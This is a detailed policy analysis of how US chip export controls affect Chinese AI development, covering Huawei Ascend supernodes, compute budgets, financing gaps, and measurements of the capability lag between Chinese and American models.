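Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them into each tightly connected group, which it calls a supernode. Its CloudMatrix 384 contains 384 Ascend 910Cs and is about 60% faster in 16-bit arithmetic than Nvidia's comparable system with 72 B300s. The Institute for Progress calls such comparisons misleading, because a buyer can connect several Nvidia systems. It thinks the number of chips available and the performance per dollar matter more.

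Huawei said in September that customers had installed more than 1,000 supernodes with 910C chips, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each has 384 chips, they contain about 384,000, more than the 274,000 that a $1 billion training run needs on paper, but they belong to many customers. Huawei designed its next system to hold up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, but the one it displayed in July 2026 had 1,024, possibly because chips were scarce.

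Supernodes also use more electricity, though China has plenty of it. The CloudMatrix needs 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's best Blackwell servers for the same performance. Data from Epoch AI suggest that energy makes up about 10% of the cost of an American training cluster, so this would add 15%. Networking makes up another 19%. If its cost rises in line with the number of chips, using 3.3 Ascend 910Cs for each B300 would add 44%. Together, these would raise the cost of the cluster by about 60%, even if the Chinese servers themselves cost no more for the same performance. That corresponds to a lag of about two months.

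The expense of chip failures is harder to estimate. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 82,000 B300s would have a failure about every half hour, while one of 412,000 Ascend 950DTs would have one every six or seven minutes. Developers regularly save a run's progress and restart from the last saved point after a failure, so each failure wastes computing time. If chips fail faster than engineers can replace them or route work around them, the run may never finish.

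Utilisation also tends to be lower on Chinese-made chips. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that it had been poor in large clusters of Huawei chips, and that Huawei's publicly disclosed training runs had used only several thousand chips. If utilisation fell from 40% to 25%, a $1 billion run would need about 660,000 Ascend 950DTs, most of the number Huawei planned to make in 2026.

### Training a model and running it

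Chinese developers already use Huawei chips for inference, which means running finished models. In December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to serve its V4.1-Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950s, and said the system was handling many real users. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an analyst who calls it a mature system rather than a laboratory demonstration.

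This is good evidence about inference, but training is harder. A user's request occupies a small group of chips for a short time, and if a chip fails, another group can take over. In training, thousands of chips work on the same computation for months, and one failure can interrupt them all. Running inference on Ascend chips can still help with training by freeing Nvidia chips for it. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to divide their chips this way.

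Developers have trained some models on Chinese chips. In January 2024, the Chinese company iFlytek released what was reportedly the first language model trained entirely on domestic hardware. DeepSeek's experience is more relevant to the frontier. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next major model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips for training.

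DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, but didn't say how much. In June the Shenzhen government said a team led by Huawei had used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train an existing 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model, adjusting all its parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). If this is true, the chips can handle a model of that size. But the cluster was less than a two-hundredth of the size needed for a $1 billion run, and post-training doesn't test whether a developer can train such a model from scratch.

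DeepSeek's V5 would be a much better test. On 3 November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported, citing several industry sources, that DeepSeek planned to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Li (2026) writes in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that Ascend 950s would be the main training hardware and full training could begin in 2027.

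Later in November, the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek was already training V5 on Ascend chips. The accounts are compatible if DeepSeek is still running tests or in the early stages, since Huawei did not plan to release the 950DT until the last quarter of 2026. All of these accounts rely on unnamed sources.

If DeepSeek releases a strong V5, the amount of compute used to train it and the share of that compute from Ascend chips will matter as much as its test scores. A successful Ascend run the size of V3's would show that the chips and software work, but it would provide little evidence about whether they could handle a run 180 times as large.

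Other developers are also moving toward training on Chinese-made chips. Huawei expects many Chinese companies to start training on its 950DT chip in 2027. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, according to Mint.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese production

The bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Huawei alone had a fifth of the market in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. But domestic companies' market share can rise without any increase in their production. If they kept making the same number of chips and imports fell by 93%, their share would go from 40% to 90% while China's total supply of new chips fell by more than half.

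Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's Huang, want China to remain dependent on American technology, because cutting it off gives Chinese companies a reason to build their own. A developer that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to put up with Huawei's software. When it can't buy them, its engineers fix the faults in Huawei's software, which makes the switch easier for the next customer. DeepSeek's new tools are an example. Rui Ma, who founded the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Wall Street Journal that tighter restrictions could speed up China's progress by making technology companies take chip development more seriously.

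The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei already can't make enough chips for its existing customers, so a larger market wouldn't increase its output unless it also got more tools and memory. Huawei has admitted that its capacity falls short of domestic demand. Price increases also suggest that supply is short. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had raised prices by 20% to 50%, as the cost of memory made it harder to increase production.

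The Institute for Progress also expects Beijing to create demand for domestic chips whatever Washington does. China's decisions to discourage purchases of the H20 and block the H200 support this, because they preserved Huawei's protected market even when Washington was willing to allow the sales.

The reply is strongest for lithography, where money and motivation take longest to produce results. Chinese companies are reportedly testing a prototype immersion machine for the older 28-nanometre generation of chips. SMIC now buys its immersion machines from ASML, which sold its first commercial one in 2003. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips with much more advanced versions in 2018. Knowing that such machines are possible should save Chinese engineers time, but one analyst cited by the Institute for Progress thinks China is unlikely to gain a meaningful share of this market within ten years.

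Memory could improve sooner. CXMT already makes about a tenth of the world's ordinary memory chips by revenue. It earned $19.6 billion net in the first nine months of 2026, so it can afford to keep producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at low yields while it learns. If yields rose from 20% to 70%, the same production line would make 3.5 times as many usable stacks. SMIC's processors might then become the main limit.

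How long that limit lasts depends partly on foreign chipmaking tools. In October 2025 most Chinese buyers could still get ASML's less advanced immersion machines, some of which can make 7-nanometre processors and advanced HBM. The Institute for Progress wants the United States and its allies to stop those sales, and in November 2026 Congress was considering tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

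## Why experiments and serving users may matter more than the final run

Lennart Heim argued in a 2025 commentary for RAND that a country that can gather enough chips for one large training run may still be short of chips for everything else its developers do. He expected Chinese developers to match the best American models that year, but thought America's main advantage was its much larger total stock of computing power, which comparisons of individual models don't show.

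Heim compares chips to factory equipment. A company with one production line can make a product as good as a rival's with ten lines, but it makes fewer units, pays more for each, and has no spare line for trying out new designs. He argues that a country with less compute can likewise train a few competitive models, but it will have fewer leading developers, try fewer approaches and serve fewer users.

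Heim's forecast was somewhat too favourable to China, since Chan still put Chinese models several months or more behind in April 2026. Heim also accepts that the controls may "bite harder" as training clusters grow, because matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about what the controls will harm first.

### Where a developer's compute goes

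The best evidence for Heim's argument is that developers use little of their compute for final training runs. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024.

| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs for released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, generated data and unreleased models | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The totals come from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year. The reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure. Without that adjustment, final runs would make up about 12% of development spending instead of 10%.

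Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, each costing $1.50 to $3 an hour. The midpoints of these ranges give about $480 million. The highest values give $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of OpenAI's development spending, so the conclusion holds even if the estimate is far too low.

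Two Chinese developers show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu estimate from stock-market filings that final runs took 12% of Z.ai's $216 million development compute budget and 23% of MiniMax's $141 million. Only MiniMax's figure fits the expectation that followers need fewer experiments because they can copy what works, and its share also falls to about 12% if the final runs for its video models are excluded. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

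OpenAI's spending also suggests that development work outside the final training run matters. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, although GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's.

The next table shows why a compute shortage reduces a follower's experiments first. In this example, the leader has 100 units of development compute and uses 10 for its final run, and the follower also uses 10 for its final run.

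| Follower's development compute | Share it needs for the final run | Units left for experiments and data | Leader's advantage in experiments and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 40 | 2.3-fold |
| 25 | 40% | 15 | 6-fold |
| 16 | 64% | 6 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | No limit |

The third row uses the ratio in Heim's chart, where the United States has 77% of total compute and China has 12%. In his text, Heim puts the American advantage at roughly tenfold. That ratio would leave the follower with nothing for experiments, so in practice it would train a smaller model or copy more of the leader's methods.

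If a $1 billion final run takes a tenth of development compute, the developer needs an average of about 570,000 H100e for development throughout the year. If the run takes MiniMax's higher share, the developer needs about 250,000. The 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted could support between about five and eleven such developers, if China used its chips for nothing else. For a $10 billion run, one developer would need between 2.5 million and 5.7 million. China might be able to support one such developer, but it would have almost no chips left to serve users.

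By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped American developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had more than a million, and Meta's AI laboratory had almost as many.

However, a large final run needs thousands of good chips in one place, whereas experiments can run on smaller clusters, so if a developer loses its best cluster, the final run may suffer first. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan said that limits on rented computing power would have a major impact on the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. He expected safeguards against distillation to affect smaller updates sooner. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge added that Moonshot and Alibaba depended more on foreign data centres than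 other Chinese developers, many of which train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips.

### Competition between users and research

Serving users can take chips away from research because both involve running models. While a chip is running a model for a customer, it can't generate training data or attempts at problems for reinforcement learning.

Lin Junyang said in January 2026 that deliveries to customers took most of Alibaba's compute. According to Mint, he said American companies devoted a massive amount of compute to next-generation research while his own team was stretched thin.

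OpenAI also uses a large share of its compute to serve users, about half in 2025. But the other half was equivalent to roughly 870,000 H100s by the end of that year. The companies may therefore differ mainly in how much compute they have left for research, rather than in the share that goes to users.

Chinese developers have shown signs of this shortage for more than a year. Kimi K2 was so slow after its release in July 2025 that Moonshot publicly acknowledged users' complaints. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. Mint concluded that the bottleneck was chips for serving users rather than for training. Moonshot's pause in new Kimi K3 subscriptions a year later had the same cause, according to Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute*.

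American developers also run short of compute, but they can legally buy more. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates the price at up to $15 billion a year.

China's disadvantage in serving users may also be smaller than its disadvantage in total compute. Somala's *Ban the H20* explains that a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so it uses only about 10% of its arithmetic speed, compared with 30% to 50% in training. Nvidia's H20 has faster memory than the H100 and, at its peak, generates about 20% more tokens a second. China's H20s could therefore serve far more users than expected from their total in H100e.

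Somala suggests that a 30-fold advantage in efficiency would let China generate twice as much output as the United States with a fifteenth of the hardware. That would hold only if American developers didn't adopt the same methods, but DeepSeek had published many of its own. One of them, compressing the attention cache, also makes memory less of a bottleneck for short and medium-length texts, which helps chips with faster arithmetic.

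### How users pay for the next model

A developer that can't serve all its potential customers also loses revenue that could have paid for its next model. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese AI models together earn about $10.7 billion a year. OpenAI earns about $40 billion and Anthropic about $65 billion, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). OpenAI alone planned to increase its compute spending from $16 billion in 2025 to about $50 billion in 2026, which is about five times the annual revenue of all Chinese models.

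Chip shortages explain only part of this difference. Chinese models cost $0.04 to $0.50 per task, while Anthropic's Claude models cost $2 to $4. Many Chinese developers also let anyone download their models, so other companies can run them without paying. Mint's 2025 article attributes this practice partly to the shortage, because a developer without enough chips can still reach users through someone else's data centre. Moonshot and Alibaba now want large users of their open models to share revenue with them.

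The shortage hasn't stopped Chinese AI companies' revenue from growing either. Zhipu's annual revenue rose 20-fold between January and August 2026, to about $1.6 billion. Before that, investors rather than customers were paying for its models. In the first half of 2025, it lost 2.4 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million, according to The Business Times' *China's cash-hungry tech firms rush to tap Hong Kong markets*.

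### Whether fewer experiments slow the search for better methods

If compute scarcity slowed the discovery of efficient methods, a Chinese developer would fall behind in both chips and algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined how much compute such discoveries had needed. He listed 36 pre-training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used for the experiments in the papers that introduced them.

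Most of these experiments were small. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, used about 4e19 FLOP, which one H100 could now perform in 28 hours at 40% utilisation. A quarter of the methods needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. "ZeRO", which introduced a way to split a model's parameters, gradients and optimiser states among chips, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

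Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under a strict compute cap. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

The experiments are getting larger, though. The compute they use has grown 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of their hardware has grown 2.1-fold (1.4 to 2.8). If that continues, a typical new method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 1e24 FLOP, excluding methods that need almost no computation. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take a month. A developer with 50,000 comparable chips, as many as DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025, could still run 50 such projects at once.

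This is good evidence that a shortage doesn't prevent most individual discoveries. It is weaker evidence on Heim's concern, which is the number of ideas a country can test. Barnett counted only successful, published experiments, and notes that failed attempts and later tests at larger scale could add a great deal to the total. At $2 per chip-hour, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on development outside final runs in 2024 would pay for more than 3,000 projects of the size he forecasts for 2028. Some of that money went to generated data and unreleased models, but OpenAI was clearly doing far more than the published papers show.

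Barnett also left out closed models and post-training, where recent progress has been rapid. However, a shortage of chips may lead researchers to stop weak experiments earlier or look for methods that need less compute. Chinese developers can also use published discoveries without repeating the failures behind them. The most likely effect of having fewer chips is therefore slower progress on new methods that American companies keep secret.

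### Lack of chips and lack of money

Chinese developers have less compute partly because of the controls and partly because they have less money. They would still have less money if Washington removed every restriction. The table compares estimates of Chinese and American spending.

| Year and measure | China | United States | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, leading internet companies (UBS) | $57 billion | Not given | About a tenth |
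| 2026, AI infrastructure (Rhodium) | $139 billion | About $800 billion | 15% to 20% |
| 2026, big technology companies (China Finance 40 Forum) | Not given | Not given | About an eighth |
| 2026, all AI spending (China Finance 40 Forum) | $220 billion | $840 billion | About a quarter |

*China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports Rhodium's Chinese total, which covers 13 listed companies. The American figure comes from *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億* (世界新聞網). *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports the figures in the last two rows, which come from a Chinese research group that considers the usual comparison misleading. The group's Chinese total includes $60 billion for training and running models. Without that, Chinese spending is 19% of the American figure, close to Rhodium's estimate.

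ByteDance adds to the uncertainty because it isn't publicly listed. In May 2026 it was discussing capital spending of up to $70 billion for the year, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* reported a figure of over $30 billion the same month. If Rhodium's total leaves ByteDance out, adding between $30 billion and $70 billion would raise China's share to between 21% and 26%.

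The estimates measure different things, so they don't show that China's share rose between 2025 and 2026. The investment bank Jefferies compared growth directly and found that capital spending by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu grew 30% over the four quarters to mid-2026, compared with 76% for American cloud companies. In the second quarter alone, the Chinese companies' spending grew faster, by 105% compared with 88%.

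The gap in spending would leave China well behind even without the export controls. Rhodium's figures imply that American companies spend 5.8 times as much as Chinese ones. If compute cost the same in both countries and the leader's effective compute grew 15-fold a year, that ratio would produce a lag of about eight months. If the controls also made Chinese compute 60% more expensive, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the lag would be about ten months. This calculation treats the controls only as a higher price, but Chinese companies may also spend less because the controls keep them from getting the chips they want.

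Tencent seems to be in that position. It had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). After the November rule, it considered moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to domestic suppliers, which already couldn't meet demand. One source expected Tencent's total spending to fall in 2027, and more money would do little to help when the company can't use what it has already budgeted.

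But cash is also getting tighter. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Logan Wright of Rhodium thinks financing will probably matter more than chips in the long run.

DeepSeek's founder once said the problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money, but in November 2026 Stan quoted him as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". The statements can both be true, because the largest models have become far more expensive and scarcity raises the price of chips.

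The start-ups Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. At American prices, that would buy two clusters large enough for a $1 billion run. Raising that much again may be harder, because China's STAR 50 index of technology shares fell 43% between late July and November.

The government could also pay, but the $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups described in RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) is less than the cost of one such cluster. *Full Stack* also says that even massive state support would struggle to overcome the limits on chips and chipmaking equipment.

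### Compute as research labour

Total compute would matter even more if AI systems did much of the AI research. Heim compares such systems to remote employees. A country with ten times the compute could run about ten times as many, and some could work on improving AI.

Somala argues that even a small initial advantage could compound into a decisive one if AI research is automated. Automated researchers would propose new designs, run experiments and learn from the results. A developer with more chips could run more of these researchers at once, find improvements sooner and use the better models as its next researchers.

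How much the lead grows depends on how much of the work AI can do. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. The table applies this limit to a leader whose training compute grows fivefold and whose efficiency would normally triple each year. The last column shows how much further behind a rival would fall each year if its compute grew at the same rate but it had no help from AI and no access to the leader's new methods.

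| Share of research that AI does instantly | Greatest possible speed-up | Added lag per year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3-fold | 1.4 months |
| 50% | 2-fold | 3.5 months |
| 90% | 10-fold | 9.4 months |

These are upper limits for each share. AI systems take time to work, and Chinese developers have capable models of their own. A rival six months behind would get similar help about six months later, so its lag in months might stay about the same.

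Somala acknowledges that automated researchers also need chips, both to run the models themselves and to train the systems they propose. If experiments are the bottleneck, adding more automated researchers would just leave more experiments waiting for chips. That would limit acceleration in both countries but preserve the advantage of whichever had more chips for experiments.

Progress won't necessarily keep accelerating, either. Suppose each new generation of models doubles the speed of research, but the generation after it requires three times as much work. Each generation then takes one and a half times as long as the one before. For progress to keep accelerating, the gain in speed has to exceed the growth in difficulty every time. Somala explains how research could speed up but measures neither the speedup nor the growth in difficulty, so he shows only that a lead could compound.

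## What the gap between American and Chinese models has done so far

If a shortage of compute slows Chinese developers, their models should take longer to match American ones as the shortage gets worse. Most measurements of this delay come from Epoch AI and two government bodies, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro covers several fields, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyber skills, such as exploiting weaknesses in software.

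| Period or date | Measured by | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight model and best model of any kind | 3 months on average |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | The same | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
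| July 2026 | CAISI (2026) | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Autumn 2026 | Epoch AI, according to Tom's Hardware | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. To measure the gap on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and counts back to the last date when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

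After DeepSeek and Alibaba released new models, the gap shrank to as little as four months, according to Epoch AI, as cited by Mint in January 2026. But by December 2025 the lag was back to about eight months, because no Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

Small changes in the scores can change these figures a lot. In that edition of the data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 and o3 scored 146.8. In Epoch AI's May 2026 edition, they scored 146.5 and 147.3, close enough to count as equal. On the day DeepSeek released V3.2, its lag was seven and a half months by the first set of scores and under four months by the second.

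The next table applies the one-point rule to the May 2026 scores. The fourth column gives the first American model that was clearly ahead of the Chinese one.

| Chinese model | Release | Score | First American model clearly ahead | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0) | 4 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 6 months |
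| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, 153.5) | 5 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5 months |

Kimi K2.5 was better than V3.2 but had a longer lag, because it came out eight weeks later and still fell short of GPT-5. The lag grows by a day each day until a Chinese model passes the next American one, then drops suddenly. A lag measured just before a major Chinese release can therefore be months longer than one measured just after.

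Epoch AI's other series compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best models of any kind. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the series isn't a second measure of the gap between American and Chinese models. It includes American open models such as Meta's Llama and leaves out Chinese models that run only on their developers' servers, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

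The open-weight series for 2026 also uses a looser test. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times with randomly resampled benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag for January to May 2026 would be six months instead of four. This two-month difference is larger than the rise from three months to four between the two periods, so the rise is weak evidence that the gap widened.

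### Tests that developers cannot prepare for

A developer can tune its models to do well on public benchmarks, which makes a lag look shorter than it is. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks, two of them closed to the public, and chose them before it saw any results. To combine them, it estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of success is

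p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then converted the models' abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the test. V4 Pro solved 97% of one set of competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On a private test of porting software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a private test of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results, so it is unlikely that a faulty setup lowered V4 Pro's scores.

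CAISI had found the same pattern in November 2025 with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model beat GPT-5 by 93% to 92% on one mathematics test, but solved only 40% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test on which GPT-5 solved 74%. Chinese models seem to trail most on long tasks that require using software tools.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did better. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cyber skills to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the British institute, AISI, reached a similar result on cyber skills. In about 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 came closest to Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which were roughly eight and five months older than it.

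AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its results are the best evidence that the gap narrowed in the first half of 2026. But they cover only one field, and the gap was longer when AISI asked models to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network.

### Kimi K3 and the scores of autumn 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, briefly seemed to have closed the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol only seven days before K3, and Anthropic had launched Fable 5 37 days before. Taken literally, the results implied a lag of one to five weeks.

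A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported very different results. Each model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached between steps 28 and 29. In 41 tasks involving known weaknesses in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average.

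The institutes called these results preliminary and did not express the gap in months. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison used the strongest version of each one rather than the version available to the public. K3 may have been both close to the frontier in front-end coding and well behind it in hacking.

The autumn scores conflict in a similar way. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* describes a 5 October analysis by Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence. He found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by only 3% on LiveBench, a public benchmark. The gap had been 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

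But LiveBench has a maximum score, so the gap in points can shrink even if the lag in months stays the same. V4.1 Flash still lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's model. Lea himself cautioned that such rankings shift, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

By late November, the gap looked wide again on a different index, the Intelligence Index of the research firm Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the added benchmarks, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. Part of the 18-point difference therefore comes from the new method, and the index does not measure the gap in months.

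Epoch AI's reported gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 is easier to compare with the earlier record, and is close to the long-run average. However, Tom's Hardware doesn't explain how Epoch AI calculated the gap, and Opus 5.5 came before Fable 5.2.

### Training compute on both sides

Up to January 2025, the training compute of the largest Chinese models grew more slowly than that of models from elsewhere. Epoch AI has since estimated the training compute of several more models. The table combines these estimates with the May 2026 scores. Epoch AI describes its figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max as speculative.

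| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | China | May 2025 | 4.0e24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8e24 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6e25 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5e25 | 145 |
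| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8e24 | 148 |

The compute used to train the best Chinese models hardly grew in 2025. DeepSeek used about 4.0e24 FLOP for the original R1 that January, and Moonshot used only 1.45 times as much for Kimi K2.5 a year later. The largest Chinese run in the table, for Qwen3-Max, used less compute than GPT-4's had two and a half years earlier. A $1 billion run, at 7e26 FLOP, would be about 120 times as large as K2.5's.

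The best American models did not follow the fivefold yearly trend either. GPT-5 used about three times as much compute as GPT-4, or 1.6-fold growth a year. The fivefold trend comes from the largest runs, such as Grok 4's, which don't always produce the best models. Half a year later, K2.5 outscored Grok 4 with about a ninetieth of the compute. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

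GPT-5 is therefore a better benchmark for K2.5, and it used about 11 times as much compute. If the leading American models of January 2026 had used the same amount as GPT-5, the lag formula would put K2.5 nearly 11 months behind, but its measured lag was about six months. To explain the difference, Moonshot would have needed to get roughly three times as much out of each operation as its American rivals did.

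Better methods or distillation could explain a factor of three, but so could tuning to benchmarks. If K2.5's true lag was closer to the eight months CAISI measured for V4 Pro, the factor falls to about two.

Training compute is also becoming harder to estimate from outside. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, with pre-training's share falling from 67% to 7%. Outsiders can often estimate pre-training compute from a model's size and data, but they know much less about post-training. The compute gap could have grown in post-training without appearing in the table.

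### Whether the record favours either side

The lag was shorter in 2025 and 2026 than at its peak in May 2024, while the gap in training compute had grown, "though not dramatically so", in Epoch AI's words. This counts against the simplest version of the case for the controls, under which the lag should have grown as Chinese training compute fell behind. The evidence is harder to interpret because reasoning models arrived during the same period and gave developers large gains for little compute.

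Another explanation, which Epoch AI offers as a guess without much confidence, is that the capability gap has been stable because the gap in the two countries' total compute has not changed much. If so, the stable gap supports the idea that compute determines how far China lags, even though China has kept pace.

The steady lag rules out some kinds of constraint more firmly than others:

- A proportional penalty would produce a constant lag, which fits the record.
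- A ceiling that Chinese developers have not reached would also produce a constant lag, until they reach it.
- Slower growth in Chinese compute would add one to a little over two months a year, or about three to six months since early 2023. The measurements are too rough to exclude the lower end of that range, since V3.2's lag changed by nearly four months between two editions of the same index.
- A fixed ceiling that already limited the best Chinese models in 2023 would have added about 21 months by 2026. No evaluator has measured anything close to that.

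The record is good evidence that the controls, as Washington enforced them, had not stopped Chinese models from improving by mid-2026. It doesn't show whether a compute disadvantage will only hold those models back or eventually stop their progress, because the largest known run cost about half a billion dollars and Harithas expected China's mixed supply of chips to fail only when runs cost several billion.

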